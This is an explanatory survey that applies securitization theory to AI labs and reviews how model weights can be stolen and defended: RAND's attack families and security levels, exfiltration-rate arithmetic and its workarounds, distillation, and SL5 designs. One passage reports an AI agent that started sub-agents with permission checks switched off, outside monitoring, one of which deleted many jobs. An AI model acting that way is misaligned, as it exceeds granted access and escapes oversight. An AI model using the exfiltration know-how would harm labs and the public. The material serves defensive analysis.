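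Scholars disagree about whether the middle column counts as securitization. Corry argues that it does not. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the term "risk-based securitization", and *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) follows work that places risk and threat on one continuum. Behind the disagreement is a reasonable worry that precaution can continue indefinitely, whereas emergencies are supposed to end. Some scholars who do count it as securitization describe the result as a milder but permanent state of emergency.

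### The same flood, three ways

Dutch flood defence illustrates the three columns. Mees and Surian read 19 national policy documents and interviewed seven policy makers and experts to find out how far the Dutch government treats climate adaptation as a matter of threat or of risk. They looked for threat words like "emergency" and "survival" and risk words like "probability" and "resilience". They also looked at who was in charge and which policy tools were used.

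One would expect threat-based treatment when a dike is giving way. The authorities order people out of their homes, soldiers arrive, and an engineer who needs to cut through a farmer's field does so without prior consultation.

Between floods, the Netherlands takes a mostly risk-based approach to flooding. After major river floods in 1993 and 1995, and the work of a committee created in 2006, it set up a Delta Law, a Delta Commissioner, a fund of about 1.25 billion euros a year until 2032, and a Delta Program that national, regional and local authorities update every year. Planners rely on scenarios and risk calculations. They have also moved from only fighting the water to living with it. For example, the "Room for the River" strategy adds nature-based measures to the usual engineering.

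Flood protection becomes a matter of normal politics when it competes with other uses of land. Municipalities test their own weak points, discuss the results with local interests and fit the measures into their spatial plans. If a council has to choose between new houses and a meadow that can hold flood water, the people who lose out can vote against it.

Mees and Surian say that the Dutch had securitized water safety before climate change reached the political agenda. That seems generous by the Copenhagen School's test. A law, a fund and a commissioner are things legislatures routinely create, and Mees and Surian report no measure that broke the rules. The 2021 Delta Program refers to an "existential task" but asks for no extraordinary powers. A country can apparently see flooding as a threat to its existence and still leave it to engineers, budgets and local councils.

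The same study also shows a drawback of ordinary treatment. Heat stress and drought have no comparable history of alarm in the Netherlands, and they get much less attention and money than water does. Several interviewees attributed this to a lack of urgency. Perhaps the Dutch could manage floods calmly and with ample funding only because earlier disasters had frightened people into building the institutions.

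The comparison with labs fails in one respect, because water has no intentions. Wæver noted that security has conventionally been about one will trying to override another, which is partly why he thought the environment fitted the category badly. Theft by a foreign state fits it very well. An intelligence service that is blocked on one route will try another, so a lab has to plan for an opponent who adapts. The temptation to identify that opponent with a particular country is also much stronger than it was with the North Sea.

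## How computer security turns into national security

Researchers in computer security had a version of this argument before frontier AI models existed. Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten (2001), in *Computer Security*, describe how it arose in a project on web browsers. They wanted to work out what a browser should protect, and engineers already had a standard answer: confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that outsiders should not be able to read the data, alter it, or stop its owner from using it. That answer has led to much productive research, but it doesn't settle whom a system should protect, or what to give up when two kinds of protection conflict. When the researchers turned to the wider field for help, they found that people used "security" to mean two different things.

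### Two meanings of a secure computer

Computer security, in the ordinary sense, means protecting people who use computers from others who might delete their files, break into their machines, lock them out or read their messages. These acts harm things that people valued long before computers, such as property, privacy and control over their own lives. Nissenbaum and colleagues compare browser security to a climber's rope, which is there so that people can climb.

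The other meaning comes from national security and relies on Wæver's account of threats to a state's survival. Such threats can justify extraordinary measures, including a large share of public money, fewer restraints on security agencies, limits on speech and movement, and shortcuts around democratic procedure.

Computer security and national security can conflict over encrypted email. Encryption gives the sender good security by keeping the message private, but an official worried about terrorism may see it as a danger because it lets people plan attacks in secret. Nissenbaum and colleagues concluded that a designer has to choose which meaning of security to serve. For their browser, they chose the ordinary meaning and set out to protect the individual user.

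*What kind of cyber security?* (Fichtner, 2018) summarises a 2005 essay in which Nissenbaum returned to the contrast. The essay uses "computer security" for protection against attacks that disable systems or corrupt data, and "cyber-security" for protection against dangerous groups that organise online and against attacks on services that a society depends on, such as banks and utilities. The choice of meaning affects who responds. Engineers deal with a virus, but police and surveillance agencies get involved when the worry is a terrorist network or an attack on the power grid.

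The theft of model weights can be described as a problem of both computer security and national security. If a rival company copies the files, the lab has lost property and can sue. If a foreign intelligence service copies them through the same vulnerability, officials can describe the loss as a shift in the balance of power, although engineers would fix the vulnerability the same way in either case.

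### Locks and strip searches

Nissenbaum and colleagues point out that anyone who feels unsafe can reduce either the threat or their own vulnerability to it. People in an unsafe neighbourhood can make themselves less vulnerable by buying metal doors, stronger locks and burglar alarms. Or they can weaken the threat with motion detectors, round-the-clock surveillance and systematic strip searches of people who look suspicious. Either approach may reduce burglary, but residents pay for their own doors, which bother nobody else, while the searches burden anyone who looks suspicious. Nissenbaum and colleagues say that, in general, weakening the threat intrudes more on the surroundings, and reducing vulnerability can cost more.

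A lab can reduce its vulnerability by encrypting its weights or letting fewer machines access them, but it then bears the expense and the slower research itself. To reduce the threat, the lab or its government would have to deter, punish or watch the people who might steal the weights, and most of the people they watched would not be thieves. A lab in a commercial race has an obvious motive to prefer measures that place the burden on someone else.

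This contrast is useful, but it doesn't exactly match the one between ordinary and national security. Nissenbaum and colleagues note that states use extraordinary measures for both purposes. A government could, for example, use emergency powers to make every household fit a metal door. Their two lists also overlap, since one includes burglar alarms and the other includes motion detectors, and many alarms work by detecting motion. The difference is presumably whether the sensor monitors the inside of the home or the street.

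They also asked designers to keep the two conceptions of security apart only when deciding which values technical mechanisms should serve, not when building them. So one can't tell from a lab's equipment which conception the lab has adopted.

### How a network becomes a matter of survival

At a White House press briefing in January 2000, which Nissenbaum and colleagues quote at length, officials moved from treating computer security as an ordinary safety matter to treating it as national security. John Podesta, the president's chief of staff, compared protecting computer systems to putting guardrails on the interstate highways. Commerce Secretary Bill Daley said the government could not hire an army large enough to protect the country's networks when private companies owned 95 percent of them. Richard Clarke, a security official, answered a question about the biggest threat by describing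 a spectrum from the teenage hacker on a joyride, through industrial espionage and fraud, to another country using information warfare. Podesta called protecting this infrastructure a high national security priority.

Nissenbaum and colleagues distinguish three arguments for treating computer security as national security. The first is that criminals and terrorists organise over computer networks. The second is that attackers could disable the networks themselves, but this argument has limited appeal because the failure of a company's system may matter only to that company. The third and strongest is that society depends on networks so heavily that an attack on them threatens everyone.

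Businesses learned to use the argument from dependence, saying that poor computer security threatened their economic interests and that those interests mattered to the nation. Nissenbaum and colleagues see evidence of success in a Senate committee's approval of an increase from $4 million to $10 million for FBI units working on hacking and "digital piracy". The Copenhagen School wouldn't count this as securitization, because a committee voting on a budget is normal politics. Still, an AI lab that asks the state to help protect its weights has a similar commercial interest in the answer, even if it is right about the danger.

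Hansen and Nissenbaum later summarized the process by describing cyber security as "computer security" plus "securitization". They found both parts in *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 report by an American expert board. The board defined security as the protection of data and systems against unwanted disclosure, modification or destruction. It also warned that the country's luck was about to run out, and that a terrorist might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb.

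Their main contribution is to explain how securitizing actors connect computer security to the security of the state. A computer network is a poor referent object, because few people would accept emergency measures to save a network for its own sake. Securitizing actors therefore connect it to something with a recognised claim to survive, arguing that a network failure would bring down the economy and so endanger the state. An individual's privacy likewise becomes a matter of collective survival only when somebody argues that the political community depends on it.

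For AI, a comparable chain might run from the weights to a lab's technical lead, then to military power, and then to the nation's survival. Each link is a separate factual claim, so one can accept that the weights are very valuable to a lab, or even to an army, without accepting that the nation will fall if they leak.

It is debatable whether the United States securitized its networks. In 1998, Buzan and colleagues set aside the Pentagon's warnings about hackers because the warnings had no cascading effects on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought that this had changed by 2009. Their evidence includes a presidential commission in 1996, a national strategy in 2003 and a prominent place for cyber security in the new Department of Homeland Security. But commissions and strategies show that an issue has priority, not that anyone broke the rules to deal with it. The digital surveillance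 and data-mining that the government justified by the War on Terror are better evidence, because citizens' groups opposed them as violations of basic liberties.

### Cascades, passwords and experts

Hansen and Nissenbaum describe three forms that securitization takes in computing. They think these forms also occur in other fields, but are unusually prominent in computing and reinforce each other.

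Hypersecuritization presents a disaster in which one failure instantly sets off many others. Buzan coined the term for exaggerated threats and excessive countermeasures. Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition, because calling a threat exaggerated assumes that somebody can already tell which threats are real. They cite a 1996 exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which Russians looted Western banks electronically, viruses caused plane and train crashes, airbases lost power, and somebody manipulated the stock market. Nothing on that scale had happened. People who warned of cyberattacks had no precedent like Hiroshima, which nuclear strategists could cite, so they used the analogy of an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

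No cascade of computer failures has yet caused a catastrophe, so warnings of one are easy to dismiss as exaggeration, but the scale of the imagined disaster makes it seem reckless to ignore them. The lack of a precedent neither refutes the warnings nor supports them. Such a cascade would also leave very little time for politics, whereas environmental damage usually builds up gradually.

Everyday security practices connect such scenarios to people's own experience. A person whose credit card number has been stolen may find it easier to believe that Russians could loot a bank. Even people who don't own a computer depend on them. In June 2007, a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency left 20,000 Danes without their medication. Governments also used everyday experience to make individuals responsible for security. The 2003 American strategy told everyone who depended on cyberspace to secure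 their own part of it, and FBI officials suggested licences for computer owners. Users, like lab employees, become both partners in defence and possible threats, because one careless person can let an attacker in.

Technification, which means presenting an issue as purely technical, is easy in computing. The subject is difficult and changes quickly, and military or commercial secrecy hides much of it, so the public must largely rely on experts. Securitization gives those experts more authority because people don't want to leave a matter of survival to amateurs. Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that the combination is especially hard to challenge. People notice an emergency, but they can easily overlook a political choice contained in a technical standard.

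They therefore warn against confusing technification with desecuritization. Taking an issue away from generals and giving it to engineers may calm everyone, but it doesn't return it to public debate. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep lab security ordinary by leaving it to the security team. The team will have to decide who may see the weights, how much to slow down research and whom to monitor, and these decisions affect people who have no say in them.

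### Estonia, 2007

In the spring of 2007, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from a park in central Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many ethnic Russians in Estonia saw this as an attack on their standing. In the large demonstrations that followed, one person died, 100 were injured and police arrested 1,300. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic, bringing down the sites of the president, parliament, several government agencies, news media and the two largest banks. Somebody also posted a fake apology from the prime minister and added a Hitler moustache to his photograph.

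Estonian officials presented these attacks as a threat to the state. The defence minister spoke of a national security situation, and a government consultant said that the attackers were trying to send the country back to the Stone Age. They had good reason to link the network to the nation, because Estonia had made its digital services part of its identity as a modern Western country. The *New York Times* called the attacks the first real war in cyberspace and urged NATO to do more for collective cyber security.

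Estonian officials wanted NATO's members to treat the attacks as an attack on the country's sovereignty, which could have triggered Article 5, the alliance's commitment to collective defence. The members did not fully accept this claim, and Hansen and Nissenbaum give two reasons why.

Nobody could prove who was responsible for the cyberattacks on Estonia. Estonian officials said they had traced some of the early traffic to addresses in the Russian president's administration, but Russian officials replied that hackers could have misused those addresses. A later wave came from hijacked computers in about 50 countries. NATO and the EU did not endorse the accusation against Russia.

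The second reason was that the damage was too small. It is hard to describe the loss of a bank's online services for an hour as war. The attackers did not get into the systems that control electricity, finance or traffic, and the *Daily Mail* remarked that nobody had died.

NATO, the EU and the Pentagon still sent teams of specialists. Over the following year, NATO adopted a cyber defence policy, created an authority to manage it and supported a new research and training centre in Tallinn. NATO had until then concentrated on its own encrypted communications, but it now also turned to its members' open systems.

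Hansen and Nissenbaum call this a partial success. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, distinguishes two things an audience can give, moral support and a formal mandate. Its example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for which Tony Blair got a mandate from Parliament without public support. Estonia, by contrast, got plenty of sympathy from the foreign press, but the allies who could have invoked collective defence did not.

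The case also suggests that a defender can do a lot without naming an enemy. A bank that can withstand a flood of traffic is safer whether the traffic comes from the Kremlin or from students. The allies could therefore help with this protection while the culprit was unknown, but they would have had to identify one before responding militarily.

However, the calmer response had a political drawback. Some Estonian officials called the attacks terrorism, and Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that this label removed any grievances of the Russian minority from the story. That left a technical problem for computer experts, who could strengthen the systems and look for the offenders but could do nothing about the dispute over the memorial.

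### Security without speeches

In the account so far, somebody has to make an argument. The Paris School, a group of scholars associated with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, thinks this misses much of how security works. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues, 2010) holds that police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and private contractors also produce security through their daily routines. They use their know-how, their databases and their habits of sorting people into groups, often without any talk of emergency. *What's in an act?* (Huysmans, 2011) calls such banal practices and devices "little security nothings" and argues that they have largely displaced dramatic speeches. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes a field still divided between "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations of the theory.

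One of the Paris School's main examples is how agencies come to treat different problems as one. European security professionals have dealt with migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, using shared methods and sometimes shared databases. Bigo calls the result a security continuum. Once migration is part of it, officials are less likely to see migration as, for instance, a matter of inequality. This can happen without any minister declaring that migrants threaten the nation's survival. Similarly, if a lab's security team used the same software to investigate theft, leaks to journalists and complaints to regulators, it might come to see all three as the same kind of offence.

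Routine can also make an exceptional arrangement permanent. In most Western countries, police came to keep order at home while armies dealt with enemies abroad. Balzacq and colleagues argue that this division has been eroding since the 1970s, as police forces work across borders and soldiers take part in counter-terrorism at home. They attribute the trend more to rivalry between agencies than to any dramatic change in crime or violence. Governments usually justify using soldiers this way by citing an exceptional threat, but the arrangement changes the professions involved, so they don't simply return to their old roles afterwards. An intelligence service that joined a lab's security team during a crisis might likewise find reasons to stay.

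Tugba Basaran's work on law, discussed in *'Securitization' revisited*, provides the most difficult case for any neat distinction between normal politics and securitization. Governments have used ordinary legislation to create waiting zones inside airports, a policy that might look exceptional. The review concludes that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitization has occurred. If that is right, a law on lab security could pass through parliament in the usual way and still not result in normal politics.

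The Paris School's evidence shows convincingly that securitization doesn't need a speech, but some of its claims go too far. Balzacq and colleagues write that any attempt at maximum security always provokes maximum insecurity, which is implausible for a bank vault, for example. And if every routine that sorts people or restricts access counted as securitization, the concept would be too broad, like Floyd's definition, under which better locks could qualify. It would cover both a rule that employees can appeal and a secret order that they can't. The Paris School is more useful as a guide to where to look for securitization, which in a lab would include the software, the job descriptions and the working relationships with government agencies.

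### When precaution has no end

Corry's distinction between threats and risks seemed to offer labs a way to take theft seriously without treating it as an emergency. But Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, show how risk management can lead back to exceptional measures. They see the War on Terror as a particular way of managing risk.

Aradau and van Munster contrast insurance with what they call precautionary risk. An insurer identifies a risk, reduces it where possible and spreads the remaining cost among many people. It accepts that some houses will burn down, because it can compensate the owners. This approach is hard to apply when the possible damage is catastrophic and irreversible and nobody can estimate how likely it is. Governments then turn to precautionary risk. They treat any level of risk as unacceptable, plan for the worst case and act without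 waiting for proof.

Aradau and van Munster argue that men held indefinitely in Belmarsh Prison as part of British counter-terrorism had to show that they were harmless, when normally the state would have had to show that they were guilty. It hardly mattered whether the evidence against a prisoner was strong or as slight as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels.

Surveillance expanded for a related reason. An official report on the London bombings of July 2005 found that nothing had marked out the four attackers beforehand. If profiles cannot identify a terrorist, the precautionary response is to watch everybody. Profiling continued, however, and much of the suspicion still fell on minorities.

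A policy of this kind has no natural end. No measure can remove all risk, so each one eventually fails, and Aradau and van Munster argue that these failures create demand for more technology and more knowledge. Emergency decisions then exist alongside office routine. Critics' usual objection, that the evidence is weak, also loses its force, because the government has already said that it can't wait for better evidence. Blair defended the Iraq war this way in 2004, when he asked whether people would prefer him to act on intelligence that might be wrong or to do nothing and hope for the best.

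Efforts to prevent weight theft are likely to turn from computer security into national security because a lab can't recall a copied file, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a successful theft is or how much harm would follow. A security team that aims for zero risk will always find another employee to monitor or another connection to cut.

But Aradau and van Munster chose their cases from counter-terrorism, and precaution doesn't always lead to such measures. They trace the precautionary principle to German environmental law in the 1970s, where regulators used it to restrict pollution without anything like the Belmarsh detentions. One likely reason is that the environmental rules restricted activities, whereas the counter-terrorism measures targeted suspects. As safeguards, labs could decide in advance how much protection is enough and require anyone who wants to restrict a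 person to give reasons.

### Five questions

These objections rule out any single test. Calm language is weak evidence, because routine practices can turn something into a security issue without a speech declaring it one. So is ordinary legislation, because a legislature can pass exceptional policies through its usual procedures. Judging a measure by how intrusive it is, as in the contrast between locks and strip searches, is not enough either, because a government can impose locks by secret order. But a measure that passed all of these tests would be very different from one that failed them all, so it makes sense to apply each test separately.

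The political scientist David Baldwin took a similar approach to security in general, asking whom a policy protects, which values it protects, from what threats and by what means. Fichtner also asks who does the protecting, since those people gain access and control. The five questions below are this reference's synthesis, and none of the scholars discussed here proposes them as a set. They are meant only to tell ordinary security from securitization.

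1. What do supporters of the measure say is at stake? They might mention property, privacy or public safety, or they might say that the nation will not survive. Hansen and Nissenbaum's work suggests checking each link between the computer system and the larger thing it supposedly keeps alive.
2. Do they name an enemy or describe a capability? "An attacker who can bribe an administrator" describes a capability. Clarke's spectrum also did this, for the most part, while Estonia's accusation against Russia named an enemy and needed evidence that Estonia did not have.
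3. Does the measure reduce vulnerability or act against others? This comes from the unsafe neighbourhood. The "others" may be inside the building, since employees can be both partners in security and suspects.
4. Does it rest on ordinary, reviewable law? Both adjectives matter. The airport waiting zones show that ordinary law isn't enough, so one also has to ask whether a court or another independent body can examine how officials use it.
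5. Can outsiders contest it? People beyond the security team and the responsible agency should be able to find out about the measure, object to it and sometimes get it changed. This is the main protection against technification, and against precautions that never end.

The last two questions probably deserve the most weight. A company or government can improve its answers to the first two by choosing its words more carefully, but it can't create an appeal procedure that way. A good answer to the fifth question can allow some secrecy. A lab doesn't have to publish its network diagrams, as long as someone independent can inspect them and the public can debate the rules they are meant to satisfy.

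Suppose a lab installs software that records everything employees do on computers that can reach the weights. The lab says it is protecting its property, and it describes a capability, an insider's ability to copy files. This looks like ordinary security. The answer to the third question is mixed, because the software reduces the lab's vulnerability by watching people, nearly all of whom are innocent. If the law limits what the lab may do with the recordings and employees can challenge how it uses them, the software is an intrusive workplace rule of a familiar kind. If the lab can keep the recordings forever, use them against anyone who talks to a regulator and refuse to explain itself, the monitoring is close to emergency treatment, even though the lab has not declared an emergency.

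Suppose a government secretly orders the lab to encrypt its weights, allows no appeal, and justifies this by saying that the nation's survival is at stake. Encryption harms nobody, and the lab's engineers may have wanted it for years. But the order is still much closer to securitization than the monitoring software with proper safeguards is, because the government could later use the same power to demand something far more harmful.

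## What it takes to stop a model from being stolen

Encrypting a model's weights protects them while they are stored on disk. But to run the model, a chip has to decrypt them, and some person or program has to hold the key. A thief can target the running machine, the key, the employee who manages it, or a forgotten, unencrypted copy. Each of these needs its own defence, and how strong it must be depends on the attacker.

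*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a widely used framework for preventing model theft. It draws on records of past attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and government specialists. RAND focused on the weights partly because they are valuable to a thief and partly because they are easier to guard than the rest of what a lab knows. Training data often come from public sources, and engineers can remember a model's design, but the weights are huge files that few people need to read directly. By the time RAND wrote the report, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of the time had already leaked and could not be recovered.

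### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND counted 38 types of attack and sorted them into nine families.

| Family | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting flaws in software, including "zero-days", which the vendor doesn't yet know about |
| Compromising credentials | Guessing or stealing passwords, or tricking staff into giving them up |
| Undermining access control | Weaknesses or deliberate backdoors in the system that checks who may enter |
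| Bypassing the security system | Configuration mistakes and less secure copies of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software, and imitating a model by studying its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment, and ways into disconnected networks |
| Physical access | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
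| Supply chain | Compromised equipment, code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, and placing an agent in a job at the lab |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes somewhere. RAND included a route if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the route likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The last criterion is reasonable because intelligence agencies don't announce their successes, but outsiders can't check those cases.

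The families of attack are largely independent, so money spent defending against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a second copy on a badly configured server. This makes defence more expensive than attack in one respect, because the lab has to defend against every family and the thief can choose among them.

### Five classes of attacker

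The number of routes a thief can use depends on their resources. RAND divided attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", according to the money, skill, staff and existing access behind them. The classes apply to operations, so the same intelligence agency might run a routine operation in the fourth class and a top-priority one in the fifth. They also describe capabilities without naming an enemy, which is the subject of the second of the five questions.

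The experts then scored each route for each class, from 1 for barely feasible to 5 for highly feasible. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the 38 routes came out as infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth. A security team that has only worried about criminals could easily overlook these eight.

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

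| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks on anyone who is vulnerable | Software updates, multifactor login, the normal protections of a cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, hardened interfaces, two independent layers of defence |
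| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The last two levels differ partly in the frequency of attacks. The top cyber powers can run SL4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using access a state has built up over decades.

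RAND is less confident about its higher security levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attacks that level is designed for, but that an SL5 system could only plausibly be claimed to stop most of them. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed on details at SL3. At the top, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND's advice on the most dangerous states is therefore a compromise between people who disagree about the basics, while its advice on ordinary hackers has broad professional support.

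### Fewer copies, fewer people

The cheapest defence is to keep the model's weights on a small number of monitored servers and delete all other copies. Having fewer copies to guard also makes most other protections easier to apply.

A lab can also reduce the number of people who can read the weights, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this. Some insisted that the number has to fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Part of the conflict goes away with a hardened interface, which is a program that sits between users and the weights and allows only certain operations. A good interface lets hundreds of people work on a model while only a few can copy it. For example, a researcher studying how a model answers medical questions needs to send it questions and read the replies, but doesn't need the files themselves.

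Those few are still a risk, because someone might bribe them, blackmail them or steal their logins. Two-person approval means that one compromised employee isn't enough. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to enforce it cryptographically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone. The rule fails if both people collude. To make this less likely, the American standards that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggest rotating the duty. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker who finds a flaw in the approval software.

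An insider can also be software. Labs now let AI agents work on their own computers, and Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as an insider threat. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own report, recounts a relevant accident that the company described there. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but can't confirm it, because its monitoring didn't cover these agents. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and nothing would have disappeared if a thief had copied files.

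### How fast a terabyte can leave

A lab can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data can leave the place where it keeps the weights. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in one byte. The files then come to 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 100 million bits per second could send them in about 22 hours, so a thief could start on Saturday morning and finish before the staff came back on Monday. If the lab limits the connection to 1 million bits per second, the same theft takes about 93 days.

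RAND includes such limits in SL4 and wants hardware to enforce them, because an attacker who has taken over a computer could switch off a limit in its software. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit at the boundary of every area that holds weights, to prevent theft over the network even if the other defences fail.

The limit is weaker than the figure of 93 days suggests. It helps only if somebody notices the theft in progress, and RAND reports that most intrusions by well-resourced attackers go undiscovered for years. A thief can also cut the time to about 46 days by compressing each number to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse. Another reason to keep few copies is that if the lab has full copies in ten places, each with its own 1-megabit limit, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a tenth of the model from each and finish in about nine days, even without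 compression.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they don't work and severely harm legitimate use. The two sides may have had different uses in mind. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text each second, which should be enough for a research team that mainly reads a model's answers but would be far too little for a public service with hundreds of millions of users. RAND therefore exempts the copies that serve customers from complete isolation, even at SL5, which leaves those copies more exposed.

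A limit on outgoing data also doesn't protect a lab's algorithmic secrets, meaning its discoveries about how to design and train models. Ten megabytes of code and notes would get through the 1-megabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. An engineer could also memorize the main idea and take a job elsewhere. RAND left these secrets out of its study because a model's design contains far less information than its weights and many more employees need to know it.

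Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also gets around the limit because it can copy abilities without copying weights. In its August report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that make the copying model clearly better at certain high-risk tasks. Even at 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts would pass through the 1-megabit connection in a little over two hours, and from outside they would look like normal customer traffic. Limits on outgoing data can protect very large files, but a lab needs other defences for everything else.

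### Protecting weights while a model runs

A chip has to decrypt a model's weights before using them, which can expose them to theft. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside a sealed-off area that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read. The chip receives the key only after it proves cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software. A hacker who controls the rest of the computer then sees only encrypted data.

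RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor may get further than the design should allow. Manufacturers also generally don't promise protection against physical tampering with the chip. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data, which current products can't prevent.

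### Suppliers, buildings and testers

A lab buys most of its equipment and much of its software, so an attacker can try to compromise a product before the lab receives it. At SL3, RAND recommends that the lab check its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. At SL5, the lab should use only software and hardware that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. If the lab can't completely trust a product, it can avoid relying on that product alone. Thiergart and colleagues propose running the traffic between buildings through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device wouldn't expose the traffic.

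Service suppliers can be a weak point too. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of the lab's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of finding out, but it found out from an outside tip. The contractors couldn't copy the model, and nobody took any weights. This supports keeping the weights behind an interface, even though the controls on who could use the interface had failed.

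Physical security begins with guards, locked data centres and searches for planted devices, and at the top level it extends to the building itself. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. These rooms have soundproofed walls, normally no windows, and shielding against the faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal what equipment is processing. Wireless devices are forbidden, visitors enter through interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

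Outside testers look for whatever the lab has missed. RAND recommends external reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3, it recommends an elite team with a large budget and access to the lab's designs and code, which also tests what an insider could do. From SL4, it says testers should have experience with intelligence agencies and actually try to get the weights out. Labs seem to be looking for similar experience in their own staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Testers who break in prove that the lab has a hole, but if they fail, they may just have missed one with the budget they had.

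### A design for SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the group's draft standard, which covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. They want labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than adopt it now. To be able to do so, labs need to start work on the buildings and chips years earlier.

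Besides weights, the draft's list of critical assets includes the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the inputs that a saboteur could poison, and the outputs that a rival could use for distillation. Its protections for weights are strictest for "covered models", whose capabilities exceed a threshold. The lab sets this threshold itself, which gives a lot of discretion to a company with a commercial interest in where it is set.

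The design has two main zones, one inside the other. Most research happens in the outer zone, a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", each within a single building, which hold the covered models. Only approved and cryptographically signed software can run in the enclaves. Anything too large for an enclave's outgoing connection has to be carried out on an encrypted drive.

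A five-level sensitivity scale, SenL-1 to SenL-5, ranks staff by their access to covered models and critical infrastructure, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each level. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least one of them must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the risks that labs describe and what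 they spend on security. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force, because an outsider can't easily find out how many employees can read the weights or whether a limit on outgoing data works. RAND also never intended its levels as a formal standard for auditing companies, so any rating involves a good deal of judgement.

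But this affects only whether Anthropic is at SL3 or a little below it. In its August report, Anthropic agrees with its critics that it could not stop a capable state. Its protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days "out of scope", and adds that no frontier developer meets that standard. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders gives some support to the "just below" rating, since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. However, RAND's example is a disgruntled employee, who may not be very sophisticated. The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner and consists mainly of the anonymous sources and Rosen's judgement.

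The same report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, hardware security keys, a list of permitted programs, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Most of the measures that RAND recommended against criminals therefore exist in some form at a leading lab. But Anthropic has blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't say which six. It has good reason not to publish its weak points, but as a result only an inspector with access to the full text could tell which controls to rely on.

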